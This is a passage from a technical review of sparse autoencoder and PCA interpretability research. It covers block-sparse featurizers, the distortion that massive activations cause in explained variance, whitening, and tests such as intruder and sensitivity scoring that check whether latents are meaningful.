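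Costa and colleagues designed the matching-pursuit SAE for hierarchies in which a general concept's direction is perpendicular to those of its subtypes, while the subtypes' directions may overlap with each other. They tested it on 20 artificial concepts, three of which had three subtypes each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but pushed the subtypes' directions too far apart. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the overlaps, until the overlaps became large.

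On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active components. This is little evidence about concepts, because the new encoder uses more computation per component and can correct for what it has already chosen. The results on CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, are more suggestive. Most latents in standard SAEs responded either to images or to text, while many in the matching-pursuit SAE responded to both. But the score used to measure this compares only a latent's average activity on each kind of input, so a latent that responds to both may not mean the same thing in each.

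None of these experiments tests rings. If the dictionary contains the horizontal and vertical directions, matching pursuit can rebuild the ring point at 30 degrees in two steps, with coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5. The reconstruction is exact, but nothing in it indicates that the two components belong together.

### Choosing blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the grouping into the dictionary. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. A linear encoder computes $b$ coordinates for each block, which can be positive or negative. The featurizer keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors and sets the coordinates of the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining coordinate by its direction and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error.

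Suppose the encoder outputs three blocks of two coordinates each: (3, 4), (1, −1) and (0, −2). Their lengths are 5, 1.41 and 2, so with $k = 1$ the method keeps only the first block, with both its coordinates. Rotating the axes within a block doesn't change its length, so the method doesn't depend on the choice of axes there. A single two-coordinate block can represent the whole ring exactly.

Unlike this basic version, a second version requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with a single learned scale. A third shortens every block by a learned threshold, removes those that fall below it, and penalizes the lengths during training.

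On synthetic data made by summing lines and curved shapes, a single block explained 93% to 97% of the variance of the matching shape, while the best-fitting latents of a TopK SAE explained 53%. The data followed the method's assumption, so this result shows that training can find the blocks when they exist but leaves open whether networks contain them.

The InceptionV1 example is better evidence about a real network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at certain angles, and SAE latents that fill the gaps between them. One 16-dimensional block was active for curves at every angle. About 59% of its variance followed a pattern that repeats once per full turn, 18% a pattern that repeats twice, and 12% one that repeats three times. Each pattern takes up a plane, so a concept described by a single angle occupied at least six dimensions. The second and third patterns disappeared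 when the researchers replaced everything except the first with noise, so the method didn't create them.

Blocks also gave interpretable results in newer image models. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes a block in DINOv3 that represents position along an arch, varying smoothly from bottom to top. In the image generator SDXL, moving within one block changed how the generated pretzels were twisted.

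### Words for a subspace

A direction can often be summed up in a phrase, and its coefficient measures how strongly the phrase applies. Describing a subspace also requires explaining how the concept varies within it. Fel and colleagues use a block's length to indicate whether the concept is present, as a latent's activity does, and run PCA on the block's contributions to find axes for the variation inside it.

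Inside a ring, though, PCA has no preferred axes, so naming them would bring back the original problem. Labelling positions on the ring, such as March or Monday, makes more sense. That works less well when the positions have no common names. Fel and colleagues arranged images from some SDXL blocks on a grid and remark that the grid's axes aren't interpretable, although neighbouring images look alike. People can see what such a block contains, but a written description would omit much of it.

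### Fitting more by construction

A larger unit can also fit more of the activations whether or not it matches anything in the network. A block of four directions can reconstruct anything that one of its directions can, and a single block with as many directions as the layer has dimensions could reconstruct every activation. Fel and colleagues accept that reconstruction can't show whether blocks are the better unit, so they compare description lengths, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for SAEs. The description length includes the bits needed to specify the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary.

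Blocks save bits on naming. Picking 16 of 4,096 blocks takes

$$\log_2 \binom{4096}{16} \approx 148 \text{ bits.}$$

Picking 64 active directions individually out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits. Grouping the directions into blocks of four can reduce this, but the sender must then transmit all four coordinates of every active block, so grouping directions that are rarely active together wastes bits.

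On DINOv3, the version with perpendicular directions gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. This reasonably answers the objection, but the results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. For the basic version, the best block size was one, two or three depending on the settings, so single directions sometimes did best. Fel and colleagues say that description length changes little near the best block size, and that only the general advantage of blocks is reliable.

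Their estimate that visual concepts have two to four dimensions also depends on the measure used. They allowed each block up to 16 dimensions and found an average stable rank of about three. Stable rank compares a block's total variation with that of its strongest direction. They also report effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. By that measure, blocks in two of the three versions used 60% to 66% of their 16 dimensions, or about ten.

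The objection applies most clearly to a test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The researchers looked for the single block or latent that best detected each class, and blocks did better at every sparsity level. But they used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, whereas an SAE latent has only one direction. Some of the blocks' advantage may come from this extra fitting.

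Fel and Lubana co-wrote all three papers, so independent tests would be valuable. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly, since these may need units that reflect order in time. Their results on image models therefore don't show that blocks would fix the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

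## Does explained variance track meaning?

In PCA, explained variance measures how much of the variance in the activity a component accounts for, and researchers usually look first at the components that account for the most. For a dictionary, it measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the activity, and researchers usually prefer the dictionary with the higher score. Both practices assume that variance and meaning go together, but most direct tests of that assumption count against it.

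### Two early studies of image classifiers

Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, treated energy compaction as a bad sign. A capsule network groups its neurons into vectors called capsules. In their network, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, each of the ten final capsules represents one digit. The capsule's length indicates whether that digit is present, and its other properties should record how someone drew the digit, such as its size and thickness. If nearly all of a capsule's variance fell along one direction, the capsule would have little room to record size and thickness separately.

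The researchers ran PCA on the capsule vectors of six versions of the network, which differed in how capsules passed information to each other ("dynamic routing") and in how strongly training rewarded the network for redrawing the input image from a capsule. Variance declined most gradually from one principal component to the next in the version with routing and a strong reward, and most steeply in the version with neither. The researchers also generated images that maximised the network's response to a digit. With routing and the strong reward, the images for 6 had a clear loop and tail. Without the reward, noise hid most of the shape.

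However, the reward for redrawing digits could have caused both effects. A capsule that must hold enough information to redraw a digit will use more of its dimensions, and images generated from it will look more like digits. A gradual decline in variance across dimensions doesn't indicate meaning by itself, since pure noise with equal variance in every direction has no decline.

In another experiment, Punjabi and colleagues moved a digit's capsule vector along individual principal components and generated images from the results. Moving along PC2 changed the digit's size, thickness or vertical position, while moving along PC1 only made the digit harder to recognise. They suggest that PC1 may mostly measure the capsule's length, which the network uses to identify the digit. They chose PC2 by trial and error, and it handled rotation poorly, but PC1, the component with the most variance, was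 clearly not the one a person would find most informative.

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, measured how much of the variance in a network's activations is needed for classification. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight blocks of layers, trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. After each block, they kept the first few principal components and trained three simple classifiers on them. In the second half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the best accuracy carried only 20% to 40% of the variance. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough.

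The averages of ten categories can differ in at most nine dimensions, so a classifier needs few components once the network has separated the categories. In the earlier blocks, however, one of the classifiers, a support vector machine, kept improving as Harley and colleagues added more low-variance components, so these weren't just noise. The common rule of keeping 90% of the variance would therefore retain far more components than the task needs in late blocks and could discard useful information in early ones.

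### Recovering known directions

Unlike the two studies above, Korznikov and colleagues could compare the learned components with the true ones, because they made their own data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation vector by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

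In the simpler version, every direction was equally likely to be active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the problem was solvable, and the other three designs had reconstructed the data in a different way. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

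In the more realistic version, some directions were active in about 6% of inputs and others in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

Nearly all the recovered directions were frequent ones, and the loss function explains why. A direction that is active with probability $p$ contributes energy in proportion to $p$, so the most frequent directions contribute about 20,000 times as much as the rarest. The probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, which means that the most frequent fraction $f$ of the directions contributes roughly

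$$1 - 10^{-4.3 f}$$

of the energy. The top 8% contribute about 55%, and the rarest half contribute less than 1%. Missing half of all the directions would barely affect explained variance.

A dictionary can reconstruct data well without containing the right directions, as a rough calculation shows. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Twenty such steps, each applied to what the previous one left, as in matching pursuit, would leave about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%. A dictionary with no correct entries could therefore explain around 90% of the variance, given a good enough encoder.

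Real activations may have fewer active directions per dimension than the test, which had one for every five dimensions (20 in 100). The same researchers' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B mostly had one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. The test's recovery rates may therefore not carry over to language models, but it does show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery of the right directions.

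### When one direction has nearly all the variance

The problem can be more extreme in language models. In the middle layers of many models, a few dimensions take very large values at a few token positions, often the first. Early feed-forward layers produce these massive activations, which cause other tokens to attend heavily to those positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle layers of ten language models.

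Training creates this concentration. In the middle layers of Pythia-160M, PC1 carries about 93% of the variance, compared with 4% to 5% in untrained copies. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's coefficient in Qwen-2.5-7B with its average value, prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the average value for each token position eliminated almost all of the increase in loss, so PC1 contributed little to prediction beyond a fixed pattern over positions.

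PC1 has by far the most variance and is vital to the model, but it contains very little information about what a text means. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. Classifiers that used the full activations averaged 79% to 86% accuracy, depending on the model, while those that used only PC1 averaged 38% to 40%. Guessing would give at least 35%. Removing PC1 from the activations made practically no difference to accuracy.

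A dominant PC1 also distorts the explained variance of an SAE. Let $e = h - \hat h$ be the reconstruction error and $v_1$ the direction of PC1. The error splits into a part $e_1$ along $v_1$ and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, so

$$\|e\|^2 = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2 .$$

The total variance splits in the same way into $T = T_1 + T_\perp$. If $w_1 = T_1/T$ is PC1's share, then summing over the inputs and dividing by $T$ gives

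$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{T_1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum\|e_1\|^2}{T_1} + \frac{T_\perp}{T}\cdot\frac{\sum\|e_\perp\|^2}{T_\perp} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_\perp .$$

In GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, is about 0.97. The SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly and misses 14% of the remaining variance. Total FVU is therefore about $0.97 \times 0 + 0.03 \times 0.14 = 0.0042$, so the SAE explains 99.6% of the total variance. When the error along PC1 is negligible, total FVU is lower than the FVU on the remaining variance by a factor of $1/(1-w_1)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is about 890.

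The table shows the effect for some of the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, all with 64 active latents.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance, total | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

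The Qwen SAE ranks first across models by total explained variance, but it explains the smallest share of the variance outside PC1, missing 33% of it.

Many published SAEs avoid the problem through preprocessing. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, FVU outside PC1 is typically only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU. It is about twice total FVU in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times total FVU in Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models. Qwen Scope's training excluded extreme activations, though, and nearly all of its gap disappears when the evaluation excludes them too. The distortion is therefore serious mainly when someone trains or evaluates an SAE on raw activations.

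### How latents share out PC1

PC1 is a single direction, so one latent could represent it. With TopK, SAEs usually split it among dozens of latents instead. Suppose an activation vector is $(a, 0)$, with PC1 along the horizontal axis. A latent pointing along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with a coefficient of $a$. Two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side can do it equally well:

$$a\,(0.5,\ 0.87) + a\,(0.5,\ -0.87) = (a,\ 0).$$

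The vertical parts of the latents cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the latents could lean in many other directions and still cancel. These arrangements all satisfy TopK equally well as long as the number of active latents stays within the limit, so each training run ends up with a different set of latents.

Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. They found 38 to 106 in each SAE, about 1% of the live latents. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a match (a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another SAE that differed only in its seed, compared with roughly 47% to 66% of all latents. Tiles also used up capacity. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least partly aligned with PC1.

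This matters because researchers often rank latents by importance, measured by how much worse the model predicts text when one latent is set to zero. Removing the second latent in the example changes the reconstruction to $(0.5a, 0.87a)$. The horizontal coordinate is too small, and the vertical one, which should be zero, is large. With a massive activation, $a$ may be far greater than anything the network normally has along that axis, so removing a tile can make the model's predictions much worse even if the tile has no meaning of its own.

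An intervention supports this explanation. For each of the 50 most important latents, Delisle and Tan removed only the part at right angles to PC1, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

As a result, the latents at the top of the ranking were the least reproducible. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Four other models in which PC1 was dominant showed the same pattern. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 was weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had matches. The distortion mostly affected the top of the ranking, which is the part researchers are most likely to examine. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation.

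### Taking PC1 out

Delisle and Tan propose subtracting each activation vector's PC1 component, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking worked about as well and required no retraining.

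The error outside PC1 also fell, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's real activations with the reconstruction harmed its predictions 44% less than before. The new method uses one extra coefficient for PC1, but an SAE with 63 latents plus that coefficient kept most of the improvement.

Another remedy is an L1 penalty, which discourages tiles because two tiles at 60 degrees need coefficients that add up to $2a$, while a single aligned latent needs only $a$. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, matches among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The two SAEs would be almost indistinguishable on the usual graph of sparsity against explained variance.

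Removing PC1 also made some important latents easier to describe. Delisle and Tan computed automated interpretability scores by having one language model describe the latents and another test the descriptions. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. For the 100 most important latents in GPT-2, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.73. When the two language models swapped roles, it rose only from 0.67 to 0.72. Scores also improved in the three larger Pythia models and Qwen, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Scores for randomly chosen latents changed much less.

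Better reconstruction did not make the SAEs more useful for recognising labels. In every model, the average accuracy of classifiers using the 20 most informative latents changed by no more than one percentage point. In Qwen, reconstruction error fell by 34%, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Excluding PC1 from explained variance corrects a serious distortion, but the metric still measures only reconstruction.

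### PCA and sparse dictionaries with the same budget

Once PC1 is excluded, PCA and SAEs can be compared fairly on how compactly they describe the rest of the activations. Delisle and Tan gave each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the 64 components after PC1 for every token, while adaptive PCA chose the 64 largest coefficients for each token. The table shows the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each method left unexplained.

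| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | TopK SAE | SAE with PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 59% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 43% | 21% | 20% |

The gain from fixed to adaptive PCA comes from choosing different components for each token. The further gain from adaptive PCA to the SAE comes from using a larger, learned dictionary, and in most models this gain is the bigger of the two. Outside PC1, these activations therefore look more like vectors that each use a different few directions, as sparse coding assumes, than vectors that all share the same few.

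The SAE has some advantages in this comparison. Its dictionary has four times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so identifying each active latent takes two more bits than identifying a principal component. Delisle and Tan also evaluated all the methods on activations from the training data, though this probably made little difference, since the SAEs' errors on new text were similar. The result is good evidence that the SAE describes activations more efficiently at this budget. It doesn't show that the latents are concepts, because random networks can also produce sparse activations.

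### Better probing with worse reconstruction

If explained variance tracked meaning, SAEs that reconstruct better should also do better on tests of what their latents represent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built a benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), that includes many such tests. Besides reconstruction, it measures automated interpretability, sparse probing (probing with one or a few latents), absorption, factual editing, and unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. Two other tests delete latents and check the effect on classifiers:

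- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two attributes, such as gender and profession, and checks whether deleting latents for the unwanted one corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes latents linked to one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

As Delisle and Tan summarise the findings, a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably improve the other measures.

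Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found a case where the two moved in opposite directions. Whitening rotates the activations into the PCA basis and rescales each component to have a variance of one. If the columns of $E$ are the principal directions and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, the whitened vector is

$$\tilde h = \Lambda^{-1/2} E^\top (h - \mu).$$

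Whitening the activations removes energy compaction by giving every direction the same variance, so explaining 90% of the variance takes 90% of the dimensions. If the high-variance directions were the meaningful ones, whitening should make an SAE's latents less meaningful, because it would give noise and signal equal weight.

Saraswatula and Klindt trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. They converted the reconstructions back to the original scale before measuring the error, so the explained variances are comparable.

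| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening lowered explained variance by about four percentage points and raised probing accuracy by about five for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The other two measures improved significantly only for ReLU. The 372% gain in targeted probe perturbation for ReLU was measured from a near-zero baseline, and the whitened ReLU SAEs scored lower than TopK SAEs without whitening. Probing is also a weak test of learned meaning, since partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones.

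Saraswatula and Klindt offer a geometric reason for the improvement. In a two-dimensional simulation with known directions, the sparsest solution often didn't match the true directions before whitening, but it did afterwards. They suspect that reconstruction gets worse because whitening amplifies directions that contain only noise, and the SAE then uses latents to represent them.

Massive activations may also be part of the explanation. When Delisle and Tan whitened the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE reconstructed PC1 less accurately and total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but the error outside PC1 fell by 39%. PC1 also dominates the layer of Pythia-160M that Saraswatula and Klindt used, where Delisle and Tan measured it at about 87% of the variance. Some of the apparent harm from whitening may therefore come from a direction that has little to do with the text's content.

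### What the missing variance contains

Explained variance counts errors of the same size equally, even when they differ in kind. Engels, Smith and Tegmark distinguish three kinds in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). An SAE can miss concepts that its dictionary doesn't contain. It can miss a dense part of the activation vector that isn't a sum of a few directions. It can also introduce errors of its own, for example by activating the wrong latent.

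They separated these by trying to predict the error from the original activation vector $h$ with a linear map. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a concept with direction $g$, and $g$ is at right angles to everything the dictionary represents. When the concept is present with strength $s$, the error contains $s\,g$. The dot product $g \cdot h$ equals $s$, so a linear map can predict this part of the error exactly. Errors the SAE introduces depend on which latents are active, which a linear map generally can't predict.

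Much of the error in real SAEs was linearly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark hypothesise that this part consists mostly of missing concepts and dense activity, and that the SAE introduced most of the rest. The evidence for this division is indirect, because it relies on artificial activations whose parts they could estimate, and the parts didn't separate perfectly. But if the division is broadly right, the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained includes concepts it missed, and two SAEs with the same FVU could differ greatly in how many they miss.

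### A small share of the activity

A component can also have a large effect on a model's behaviour while accounting for little of its activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an example in Claude. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token later. They use the name J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions with positive coefficients.

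According to Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once, and together they make up less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. Deleting the J-space's most active contents reduced performance on multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

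More specific changes had the effects expected from the directions' labels. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the direction for "spider" was active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. A ranking by variance could easily have passed over such directions in favour of higher-variance but less informative ones.

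The important result is that the directions have these effects, not that they are readable, since each comes with a word attached. The figure of less than a tenth needs careful interpretation, because "activity" may not mean variance, and the J-space isn't an ordinary subspace with a fixed share of the activity. The vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so combinations of enough J-space directions might reconstruct any activation vector. The share therefore depends on how many directions may be active at once, a limit that Gurnee and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary.

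## Which tests of interpretability tell trained components from random ones?

Explained variance is a poor measure of whether components are meaningful, so researchers also test directly whether people can make sense of them. Since the results with random transformers came out, researchers have tried other kinds of test and checked more carefully which scores fall when random numbers replace trained weights.

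### Scoring a description

In automated scoring, one language model describes a latent and another, the judge, tests the description on new texts. Suppose the description is "units of measurement", and the judge sees 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that don't. It picks 45 of the active texts (hits) and 15 of the inactive ones (false alarms). It has classified 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 texts correctly, so its accuracy is 0.80. With a description as vague as "English text", the judge would pick all 100, for an accuracy of 0.50.

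The even split makes the description look more reliable than it is. Suppose the latent is active on 1% of ordinary texts, or 100 out of 10,000. At the same rates, the judge would correctly pick 90 of those 100 and wrongly pick 2,970 of the other 9,900, so only about 3% of the texts it picked would activate the latent. The description separates the two groups fairly well, but it would be a poor way to find active texts in a large collection.

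The judge's task also varies. In detection, as in this example, the judge decides whether anything in a text activates the latent. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some of the tokens and the judge decides whether the latent is active on those. In simulation, which Cunningham and colleagues used, the judge predicts the latent's activation on each token.

### Finding the odd one out

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the first model described it badly. Intruder tests avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced them in 2009 for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics. People saw several words from one topic mixed with an intruder that didn't belong, and tried to spot it. Topic models that fitted the documents better did not produce topics that people found more coherent.

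Paulo and Belrose (2026) adapted the test to latents in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't put the difference into words. Each question has five snippets of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. A judge who picks the intruder at random will be right 20% of the time.

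Human judges were right 64% of the time on 105 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. If a judge either recognises the pattern or guesses with a 20% chance of being right, the judges recognised it in about 55% of the questions, since 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Only a strong model can stand in for a human judge on this task. The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, whose scores had a correlation of 0.87 on the 40 latents they both judged. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores on the full set, although it did somewhat worse than the humans on most latents. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, was right only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ones.

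Of the older methods, fuzzing agreed more closely than detection with the human intruder scores for the same latents. The correlations were 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute and needs no large language model. A small embedding model turns each snippet into a vector, and the score measures whether a new activating snippet is closer to other activating snippets than to inactive ones. The correlation between these scores and the human ones rose from 0.42 to 0.78 after they adjusted the embedding model for the task. They adjusted it using another network's latents, chosen from those with high fuzzing and detection scores, so the new method may share some of the older methods' biases.

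The study did not include an untrained SAE or a random network. A latent that activates on a single word, as many do in random transformers, should pass an intruder test easily, because the same word would be highlighted in four of the snippets but not in the fifth. A high score means that the texts that activate a latent have something in common, which can be true even if the network has learned nothing.

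### Weak activity

A description that fits a latent's strongest examples can fail on the rest. In Paulo and Belrose's study, human judges were right 78% of the time on snippets from the most active tenth of a latent's range. Accuracy was lower for weaker activity, but clearly better than guessing even in the lowest tenth.

In another version of the test, all five snippets activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weakly activating snippet among very strongly activating ones 51% of the time, but it picked out a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. If most latents simply switched on for one concept, strong and weak snippets would look alike, and accuracy would be about 20% for every combination.

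Yes-or-no scoring can't detect a description that is wrong about how strongly a latent activates. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead give the judge a description and three texts on which the latent has high, middling and low activity. The judge has to rank the texts by activity, and only a perfect ranking counts, so guessing succeeds one time in six. To test the method, they made 80 artificial latents, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped high and middling activity. The ranking test gave the correct description the higher score for all 80 latents. Yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22, as expected, since both descriptions agree about which texts activate the latent.

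Zhang and Wang applied the ranking test to more than 600 SAEs. They also measured each latent's share of the total activity on an input $x$,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j(x)},$$

and averaged it over inputs. If three latents have activities of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The quarter of latents with the largest average shares had a ranking accuracy of 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

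The difference is small, but it matters because the latents with the largest shares make up most of an SAE's description of an input. It was 5 to 6 percentage points for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, about 1 point for ReLU SAEs, and not significant for JumpReLU SAEs. The tiles that Delisle and Tan found in TopK SAEs could partly explain this pattern, since tiles are highly active, have little meaning of their own and become rarer with an L1 penalty.

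The main judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, and Paulo and Belrose's result for Llama 3.1 8B is a reason to distrust judges of that size. But the difference persisted on six SAEs when Zhang and Wang also used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write and judge descriptions.

The ranking test is part of Zhang and Wang's broader proposal that latents should be "atomic interpretable units", with one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent. They acknowledge that a good ranking score doesn't prove that a latent represents only one concept. Testing latents one at a time also can't show that a concept has only one latent. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They were rarely active together, but their directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction usually made the model favour the same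 word. Each latent could have an accurate description even though the two had much the same effect.

### Texts that a latent misses

All the tests so far start from texts that activate a latent, so they don't measure how many similar texts fail to activate it. A latent that is active on only half of all passages about watermelons would still have a clear description and a good intruder score. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure these failures in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model 15 short passages that activate a latent, without a description of it, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

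In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, sensitivity was only weakly correlated with automated interpretability scores (0.24). Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

With only ten passages per latent, chance could account for some of the 82. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 has about a 3% chance of responding to five or fewer of ten independent passages, so 1,347 such latents would produce about 44 scores of 0.5 or less. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23 lowest scores, because a latent with a sensitivity of 0.8 would respond to two or fewer passages less than once in 10,000 tries.

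A latent might also appear insensitive because the generated passages were unsuitable. To check this, annotators compared passages with a latent's real examples without knowing each passage's source. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures are therefore mostly due to the latents rather than the language model's writing.

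These figures probably underestimate the problem. Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rarely active or that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed about 80% of the sample and may have favoured simple latents. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Absorption, which is more common in larger dictionaries, would have this effect.

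High sensitivity isn't evidence of learning, because a random network's single-word latents would also respond to nearly every new passage containing their word.

### Comparing latents with human labels

If people have already labelled the data, researchers can check latents against the labels without using a language model as a judge. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using two collections of photographs. In CUB, annotators marked 312 attributes of birds, such as belly pattern. In COCO, the labels name the objects in everyday scenes. The researchers trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, then looked for the latents that best matched each label.

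They allowed up to three latents per label, since an SAE may split a concept across several latents. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have striped bellies. Latent A is active on six of these and on no other birds, which gives an F1 score of 0.75. The procedure sets those six aside and looks for the latent that best covers the other four. Latent B is active on all four, but also on two birds with plain bellies. Together, A and B cover all 10 striped birds and two others, which raises F1 to 0.91. The search stops early if another latent wouldn't improve F1.

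A latent could match a label for the wrong reason, for example because birds with striped bellies often appear against the same background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit one attribute at a time. If an edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one, latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and latents matched to "solid" should switch off. Each group counts as 1 if any of its latents is active and 0 otherwise. With $\Delta$ for the average change across all the edited pairs, the score is

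$$\Delta_{\text{added}} - \Delta_{\text{removed}}.$$

If the right latents switch on in 40% of pairs and off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The COCO edits only remove objects, so only the second term applies to them.

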